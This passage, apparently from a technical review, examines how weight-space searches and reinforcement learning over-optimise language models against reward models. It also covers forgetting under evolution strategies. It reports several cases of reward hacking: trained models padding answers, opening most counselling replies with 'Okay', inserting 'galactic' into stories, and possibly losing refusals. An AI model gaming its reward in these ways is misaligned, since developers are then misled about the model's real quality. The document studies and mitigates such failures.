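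The minimum and the median also need scores with a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. If one reward model scores every answer to a prompt 2 points lower than the other models do, it alone determines the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

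A weight-space search can take the minimum across reward models either for each answer or after averaging each reward model's scores. Suppose a language model's answers to two prompts score 0.9 and 0.3 on one reward model and 0.3 and 0.9 on another. Both averages are 0.6, so their minimum is also 0.6, which hides the disagreement. Taking the minimum for each answer first gives 0.3 and 0.3. A search that relies on the ensemble to catch errors should therefore combine scores answer by answer.

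Eisenstein and colleagues tested how different the reward models need to be. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 sampled answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

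Ensembles of five reward models improved the results, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the chosen Reddit summaries beat the original model's 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five from the same pretraining run, and 90 per cent with five from different runs. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them. Taking the minimum was generally worse, although it had an advantage in the table above.

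Ensembles also reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning but did not stop it. In one experiment, a model trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and lists were equally common among the answers annotators preferred and those they rejected. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones and left out many of the numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes.

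Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where the reward models extrapolate in the same way. The models then disagree little where their scores are least reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several language models judged solutions to GSM8K problems. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but in long runs the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

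These results come from reinforcement learning and best-of-n. In a search over weights, an ensemble should help most with biases that come from one reward model's training run and affect every prompt. Averaging over reward models can remove such a bias, which would remain after averaging over 200 prompts. Neither kind of averaging helps with a bias that affects every prompt and every reward model.

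A full-length swarm run with an ensemble of five reward models would need up to 1.02 million scorings, but no extra answers. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute because the members share most of their weights and differ only in their output layers or LoRA adapters. In one comparison it cites, the design with separate adapters protected better against reward hacking.

### Taking length out of the score

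When all the reward models share a known bias, developers can subtract it directly. ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built on UltraFeedback-style ratings, predicts separate scores for qualities such as honesty, safety and verbosity. A small network then decides how much each quality should count for a given prompt. Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so any positive combination of them would have favoured long answers. Before combining them, Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted each one:

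adjusted score = original score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each quality so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference set of answers. For ordinary linear correlation, λ is the slope of the best-fitting line of the quality's score against verbosity. If helpfulness rises by 0.3 on average for each extra point of verbosity, λ is 0.3, and an answer with 2 extra points of verbosity loses 0.6 from its helpfulness score.

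The correction removes the average relationship between length and score, so it also penalises answers that are long for good reason. It holds only for answers like those in the reference set. If the search finds much longer answers, the original score may rise faster with length than the fitted line does, and longer answers would again get higher corrected scores.

*ESSA* used ArmoRM as the scorer in an evolutionary search, but that experiment doesn't show whether the length correction prevented exploitation. Correcting for length also leaves other stylistic biases in place.

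### Penalising exploits as they appear

Developers rarely know all of a reward model's biases in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that looks for them during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits among the high-scoring ones. It can add one new penalty each time. Another language model then checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

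The team trained a model with 35 billion weights for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing stories. They measured quality with benchmarks not used in the reward. Scores are comparable only within a task.

| Reward | Counselling, best point | Counselling, final | Stories, best point | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
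| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone raised reward-model scores but made the answers worse. About 60 per cent of the counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". A weight-space search could also pick up general habits like these.

The model that proposed the counselling penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have inflated the gain. But with a different judge, Kimi-K3, the final scores were 3.54 without the penalties and 4.06 with them, an even larger gap.

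Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which the better answer avoided the known exploits, equal to half the original training set. Accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. Training against the new reward model again raised scores while quality declined, and most of the exploits were new.

All these tests used reinforcement learning. In a swarm search, each new penalty would change the utility function, so the search would also have to update its records of the best positions. Otherwise, an expert that scored well through an exploit would remain the global best and keep attracting the others. If the program saved the answers behind each record, it could rescore those answers without generating new ones.

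### Fresh prompts, early stopping and a second scorer

Changing the prompts each round makes it harder for a search to benefit from lucky scores on one set of 200 prompts. Evolution strategies can do this without extra computation, because each step compares only models that answer the same prompts.

Model Swarms also compares new scores with old ones, so if the prompts changed each round and one round had easy prompts, a position from that round might stay the global best for the rest of the run. To avoid this, the search would have to rescore all 20 personal bests and the global worst on each new set, which would roughly double its work. Fresh prompts would then reduce overfitting, but they would not remove a bias that appears on every prompt.

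Early stopping can limit over-optimisation if the developer monitors a measure that the search does not use. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, keeping the best point instead of the last would have raised the benchmark score of the model trained on the reward model alone from 3.37 to 3.69. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the developer would be using the same benchmark to choose the model and to measure its quality. Model Swarms stops when its global best score has not improved for ten iterations, but an exploit that keeps raising the score would keep the search going.

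A developer could use a second reward model as the outside measure, either to decide when to stop or to choose among finished experts. For example, after hundreds of swarm runs, the developer could take the 20 experts with the highest utility and have the second reward model score their answers to 550 new prompts. This takes 11,000 answers, about 5 per cent of one full-length run. The developer would need another set of prompts to report the final score, because picking the highest of 20 scores again favours experts that did well partly by chance.

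A second scorer should have different pretraining and different preference data from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. They also found that reward models from the same pretraining run as the scorer overrated the answers that scorer rated highly. The search should not use the second scorer too often, or it will end up exploiting that scorer too. The second scorer also can't improve the shortlist, so if all 20 experts pad their answers, the best it can do is pick the one that pads least.

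### Penalising distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning usually limits exploitation with a KL penalty, and a weight-space search could use one too. Instead of f(θ), it would maximise

f(θ) − β × KL(θ, θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting model and β sets the price of moving away from it. The search needs no gradients to calculate the penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, programs often estimate it from the two models' log-probabilities for each token, which requires running the original model once over each finished answer. The estimate assumes that the changed model samples its tokens at random. Searches that always take the most probable token would need to compare the two models' full probabilities at each position.

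The penalty also weakens intended steering. Suppose the original model has a 10 per cent chance of giving a long answer to a prompt, and the scorer gives long answers 0.2 more than short ones. In the swarm experiment, the verbose scorer puts this gap between two equally good answers that are 40 length percentiles apart. If the search could reach any set of output probabilities, the best one would multiply the odds of a long answer by e^(0.2/β):

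| β | Chance of a long answer after the search |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 per cent |
| 0.1 | 45 per cent |
| 0.05 | 86 per cent |
| 0.02 | over 99.9 per cent |

A developer who wants long answers almost every time needs a β of about 0.02, because at 0.2 the model would still give mostly short ones. The higher β gives the developer less control, since the same objective moves behaviour over a narrower range.

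The formula applies equally to wanted changes and exploits. If 10 per cent of the original answers have an overconfident tone, and the reward model mistakenly gives that tone an extra 0.2, the tone will spread as quickly as length does. The penalty works much better against behaviour that is very rare in the original model. At a β of 0.05, an exploit with the same 0.2 advantage rises from a chance of one in a million to only about one in 18,000, though a much larger advantage could still make it common. This may be why a small penalty stopped the GRPO-trained model from printing meaningless symbols in the conciseness experiment. There is less reason to expect the penalty to protect against ordinary biases in style.

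A KL penalty can also preserve bad behaviour that the original model already has. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, once training with such a penalty is close to its optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the penalised reward.

A better scorer reduces the need for a KL penalty and so restores some of the control that the penalty removes. When Ramé and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the best setting was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, because the model trained with WARM could move further from its starting point before its quality declined.

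In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), which tested supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, a weak KL penalty hardly reduced the loss of earlier abilities, while a stronger one could slow learning of the new task without bringing those abilities back. A penalty calculated only on the search prompts would also miss changes on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues found that ES training on one task shifted the model's answers on others.

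Developers can penalise distance in weight space instead. Anchored weight decay, which Schweighofer and colleagues introduced for ES in 2026, adds a pull towards the starting weights at each step:

θ_new = θ + α × g − α × λ × (θ − θ₀)

Here g is the usual ES direction, α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the pull. The anchor must be the starting model. In gradient fine-tuning, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made models lose earlier abilities faster.

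Suppose the anchor pulls the weights back by 1 per cent of their distance from the start at each step. After 500 equal steps in random directions, the weights would be about 22 step lengths from the start without the anchor and 7 with it. If all 500 steps pointed in the same direction, they would be 500 step lengths away without the anchor and 99 with it. The anchor limits useful movement as well as random drift, and in this example it limits useful movement more.

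*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used the method in a weight-space search to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse harmful requests. The search used only 30 training prompts. A language model graded whether VibeThinker-3B refused harmful requests and how helpfully it answered harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would get no marks on the harmless half. Unsafe answers became less common, and accuracy on mathematics changed little.

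Claude Opus 4.8 both guided the search and judged the result, so the experiment can't show whether the search exploited the judge's errors. Latif and colleagues leave confirmation by an independent judge to future work.

LoraHub's penalty on large mixing coefficients is a similar restraint and may be one reason it steered answer length less than Model Swarms did.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* concludes that research has not shown that weight distance or KL divergence generally predicts lost abilities, so a developer would still need a separate measure of quality to choose β or λ.

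### Blending back towards the starting model

Each value of β needs its own search. Interpolation takes less compute because it needs only one search, after which it keeps part of the change that the search made to the weights. The arithmetic is the same as for scaling a task vector. Testing eleven settings on 200 new prompts takes 2,200 answers, about 1 per cent of a full-length swarm run, and scores from a second reward model can be used to choose a setting.

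Interpolating between the starting model and the model found by the search could undo some over-optimisation if quality rises and then falls along the line between them. The blends may differ from earlier models in the search, because the search may have followed a curved path. After a swarm search, the developer would also have to choose which starting model to blend towards.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists model merging among existing remedies for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, and Latif and colleagues mention earlier work that blended fine-tuned models with safer ones. Neither paper tests such a blend after a weight-space search.

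Blending back also weakens the intended change. It helps most when the unwanted behaviour appears only near the end of the line and the wanted behaviour appears earlier.

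## What else the search changes in the model

A utility function depends only on a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. If two settings of the weights give the same answers to 200 everyday requests, they get the same utility, even if one of the resulting models has lost most of its knowledge of chemistry or no longer refuses to help with a burglary. The search may therefore return either one. Adding prompts helps, but an assistant has far more abilities than a search could test.

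Gradient training carries the same risk. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on a new objective can degrade the base model's existing abilities. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's safety guardrails. Weight-space search could do more damage for the same gain if it moves the weights further. Most of the evidence on this comes from evolution strategies (ES), which add random noise to every weight.

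### Forgetting after the task is learned

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number puzzle Countdown and tested saved copies of the model on HellaSwag, which was not used in training. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

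After 500 iterations, ES had also moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their original values as GRPO had, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ES changed nearly all the weights, while GRPO left about 95 per cent of them within a millionth of their original values. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes.

The forgetting result comes from one model, one training task and one other benchmark, and only GRPO had a KL penalty.

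### Four tasks in a row

Hoy and colleagues removed that penalty and trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. They used 200 training prompts and 100 iterations of ES for each task. After each task, they tested the model on MMLU's exam questions and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word.

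| Stage | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| After Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| After mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| After chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| After BoolQ | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

ES lowered the MMLU score by 3.7 points, and GRPO raised it by 0.8. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the 3.7-point drop is far too large to come from the choice of questions. On IFEval, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3, but with only 541 prompts, either change could be due to chance.

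Models trained with ES also lost some of what they had learned earlier in the sequence. Averaged over three random seeds, Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 75.4 per cent after the second stage to 64.9 after the fourth, while accuracy under GRPO stayed at about 70. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy over the three later stages fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent under ES and rose from 37.8 to 40.3 under GRPO. Some side effects of ES were beneficial, such as a rise in Qwen3-4B's chemistry accuracy from 63.8 to 69.5 per cent before the model had trained on any chemistry.

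Longer runs made the forgetting worse. With 300 iterations per task instead of 100, ES did better on single tasks, but when tasks were trained in sequence, its accuracy on earlier ones dropped sharply. Hoy and colleagues therefore used 100 iterations for the rest of their sequential experiments, and the ES results in the table come from these shorter runs. A developer who searches until the score stops rising would probably see more forgetting than the table shows.

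### Shifts on other tasks

Hoy and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the models before and after each stage, on test prompts from all four tasks. They then divided the average shift on the other three tasks, summed over the four stages, by the summed shift on the trained task. A ratio of 0 means that only answers on the trained task changed, and a ratio of 1 means that answers on the other tasks changed just as much. The ratio was 0.533 ± 0.407 for ES and 0.228 ± 0.108 for GRPO (± standard deviation across three seeds).

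Most of the spread under ES comes from how much chemistry training shifted the model's chemistry answers, which ranged from 0.106 to 3.062 across seeds. This shift is part of the ratio's denominator. With every other shift at its median, the ratio would be 0.97 for the smallest chemistry shift and 0.14 for the largest. With this much variation, three seeds are too few to establish that the two averages differ.

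The separate shifts are better evidence. Each of the four training stages has three other tasks, which gives 12 combinations, and the median shift was larger under ES in all of them. In nine, all three ES values were above every GRPO value. After mathematics training, for example, the median shift on chemistry questions was 0.313 under ES and 0.010 under GRPO. But in one GRPO seed, chemistry training shifted the model's BoolQ answers by 4.431, more than ES shifted any untrained task.

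### Why ES moves the weights so far

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance by considering weights that don't affect the score. The noise for such a weight is unrelated to the z-scores that multiply it, so each step moves the weight at random.

The size of the random step follows from the update formula. A weight changes by (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N), where α is the learning rate, N the number of noise vectors and each ε the noise on that weight. The squared z-scores add up to N, so the step has a variance of (α²/N²) × N = α²/N. Steps in different iterations are independent, so their variances add up. After T iterations, the expected squared distance for a model with d such weights is

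squared distance = α²dT/N

Mathematicians call this kind of movement a random walk. For the first stage of the experiment, α = 0.00075, d is about 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30:

0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500

The square root is 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. The formula predicts 122.5, 150.0 and 173.2 after the next three stages, and the measured distances were 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights a distance of only 1.84 by the end. ES typically moves each weight by only about 0.0014 in the first stage, but these changes add up to a large distance across 4 billion weights.

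The prediction also held in runs of 500 iterations. The squared distance grew 3.6 per cent more slowly than the formula implies for Qwen3-4B and 2.4 per cent faster for Llama-3.2-3B. The main exceptions under ES were the small sets of weights that rescale the network's internal signals. Many of these moved quickly at first and then stopped, as expected if the task constrained them. GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps.

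The theory fits what Abdi and colleagues observed after Countdown accuracy levelled off. Because ES uses z-scores, the random walk continues at the same pace even when there is nothing left to learn. The theory also suggests that their ratio of a thousand depends as much on how far GRPO moved as on how far ES did. With the step size and population that Qiu and colleagues used, the formula gives a distance of about 79 after 500 iterations on a model with 1.5 billion weights. That is close to the 87 in Hoy's first stage, where ES moved only 87 times as far as GRPO.

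### Why the trained task survives

Although the total distance is 87, the random movement in any one direction is tiny. In the theory's simplest case, where the score rises in a straight line and contains no chance variation, ES moves an average of 0.00075 per step along the direction that raises the score fastest, or 0.075 over a hundred steps. Random movement along that direction is only about 0.0014, because the random steps mostly cancel out. Nearly all of the distance comes from movement in billions of other directions, which has little or no effect on the trained task.

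A direction that has no effect on Countdown may still affect what the model knows about history, and the Countdown score would not stop the search from moving along it. Hoy and colleagues tested this by moving the weights different distances along the direction of the ES update, the direction of the GRPO update and random directions. Moving along the ES direction lowered MMLU and IFEval scores about as much as moving along random ones. The GRPO direction lowered them more per unit of distance, but GRPO moves the weights such a short way that this matters less.

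They suggest that moving the weights randomly harms general abilities only beyond a certain distance. This would help explain why the model forgets more in longer runs, since 300 iterations move the weights 1.7 times as far as 100 do.

By the same formulas, useful movement is proportional to αT and drift is proportional to α√(T/N). A developer can therefore halve the drift without changing the useful movement by using four times as many noise vectors per step, or by taking four times as many steps of a quarter the length. Either way, the search has to test four times as many models.

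### The path between the two solutions

The ES and GRPO updates are almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them was about 0.0001 to 0.0003, where 0 is a right angle. When Hoy and colleagues interpolated between the final models in steps of a quarter, accuracy on the four trained tasks stayed close to or above the straight line between the two models' scores, though one might expect a blend of two such different models to work badly.

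The random-walk theory explains this too. The difference between the two models is almost entirely ES's random movement, which hardly affects the trained tasks. Going from the ES model to the GRPO model gradually removes that movement, while ES's useful update shrinks and GRPO's grows.

If the random movement caused the losses on MMLU, they should shrink as the weights are blended back toward the originals. The halfway blend is a distance of about 87 from the original weights, as far as ES had moved after its first stage, when the model scored 77.0 on MMLU. A similar score for the blend would support the theory, but the interpolation test covered only the trained tasks and did not include MMLU.

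### Evidence against broad forgetting

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes the claim that moving the weights far causes forgetting. In its experiments, three models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on five other tasks. A fourth was trained on harder mathematics and tested on four non-mathematical tasks. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The table gives average accuracy on the other tasks, calculated from the paper's scores for each task. The last three columns show how often at least one of 32 answers was right.

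| Model | Before, one answer | ES | GRPO | Before, 32 answers | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.9 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 |

ES caused no broad loss on any of the four models. With 32 attempts, it also did better than GRPO on all four. One reason, according to *Beyond the Best Guess*, is that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few high-scoring answers, while ES keeps a wider range of correct solutions. But GRPO did better on all four models with one attempt, which is the more relevant comparison for an assistant that answers each user once.

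Accuracy fell on some individual tasks, which the averages obscure. ES lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, from 27.6 to 24.9 per cent, though GRPO lowered it almost as much. On Qwen2.5-7B, ES lowered accuracy even on GSM8K, the task it trained on, from 91.8 to 91.0 per cent. That run is therefore weak evidence of how much a successful search would harm the model's other abilities.

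The paper also reports that the trained task didn't need most of the changes. Resetting every change smaller than 0.0015 restored between 78 and 93 per cent of the altered weights to their original values, and accuracy on the task stayed broadly stable. The paper concludes that ES works through a small set of larger changes. However, a random walk also produces many small changes and a few large ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 79 per cent of the changes were below 0.001. A bell curve with that share below 0.001 would have about 94 per cent below 0.0015, close to the measured 92 per cent. The sizes alone therefore don't single out any weights as special.

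The paper attributes Abdi's result to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy's experiments also found losses and also used only 200 prompts per task. But the formula for the random walk has no term for the amount of data, so more prompts would not shorten the walk. If overfitting is the cause, the damage comes from what the model learned, not from this random drift. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding random noise to the starting model until it has moved as far as the ES model, then testing it on HellaSwag. A similar fall in accuracy would show that drift alone is enough to cause the loss.

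### Why low KL divergence is weak reassurance

Qiu and colleagues took the lower KL divergence of ES in the conciseness experiment as a sign that the model had kept its earlier abilities. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) offers some support for this reading, citing a 2025 finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting rises with KL divergence from the base model.

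But KL divergence depends on the prompts used to measure it. Qiu and colleagues measured it on short questions much like the training ones. Hoy and colleagues found the same pattern on the trained task, Countdown, where the average KL divergence after the first stage was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. On chemistry questions, the order reversed, with 0.13 for ES and 0.04 for GRPO. The two papers' results are more consistent than they seem, because ES can change answers less than GRPO on the task it optimises and more on other tasks.

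### Does a swarm search drift too?

A swarm search cannot take a random walk of this kind, because with ten experts it moves in at most nine dimensions, not the billions in which small movements could add up. Model Swarms also returns the best position it found, so the result stops changing once the score stops improving.

The losses from the search would be more systematic. Suppose one of the ten experts learned to write code, and the scorer rewards short answers. In a simple blend of the experts' weight changes, a coefficient of 0.1 keeps a tenth of the coding expert's change, and a coefficient of −0.3 subtracts almost a third of it from the base model. The search will choose either coefficient if it raises the answers' scores. The coefficients also determine how far the blend lies from the base model. If the ten experts' changes are equally long and orthogonal, their uniform average lies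 about a third as far from the base as any single expert does. A blend of two experts with coefficients of 2 and −1 lies more than twice as far from the base as a single expert.

A model may lose some abilities before the search starts. *CapTrack* (2026) compared several kinds of further training and found that instruction fine-tuning, which Feng and colleagues used to make their ten experts, causes substantially more forgetting than preference optimisation. The losses went beyond factual knowledge, with particularly strong changes in robustness and default behaviour. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* notes that LoRA adapters can also degrade earlier abilities, sometimes about as much as full fine-tuning does.

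Readers can learn little about such losses from the scores that Feng and colleagues published for the steered models. Both the verbose and the concise objective included general quality, so a model that lost it would have scored lower in the search. Neither objective measured the model's knowledge of chemistry or its ability to follow a format.

Refusals are a particular concern because they are usually short. If a prompt asks for something harmful, the verbose scorer's length term favours a long, helpful answer over a brief refusal, and only the general score can offset that. The concise scorer's length term favours short answers, so it could reward refusing requests that deserve an answer. Even if the search prompts contain no harmful requests, a change that makes answers longer on all prompts could make refusals less likely.

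Running MMLU and IFEval on a steered model would take 14,583 answers, about 7 per cent of the number one full-length search takes. The uniform average of the same ten experts is the natural comparison for the steered model, because any damage from the experts' training affects both. A test of refusals would need both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.
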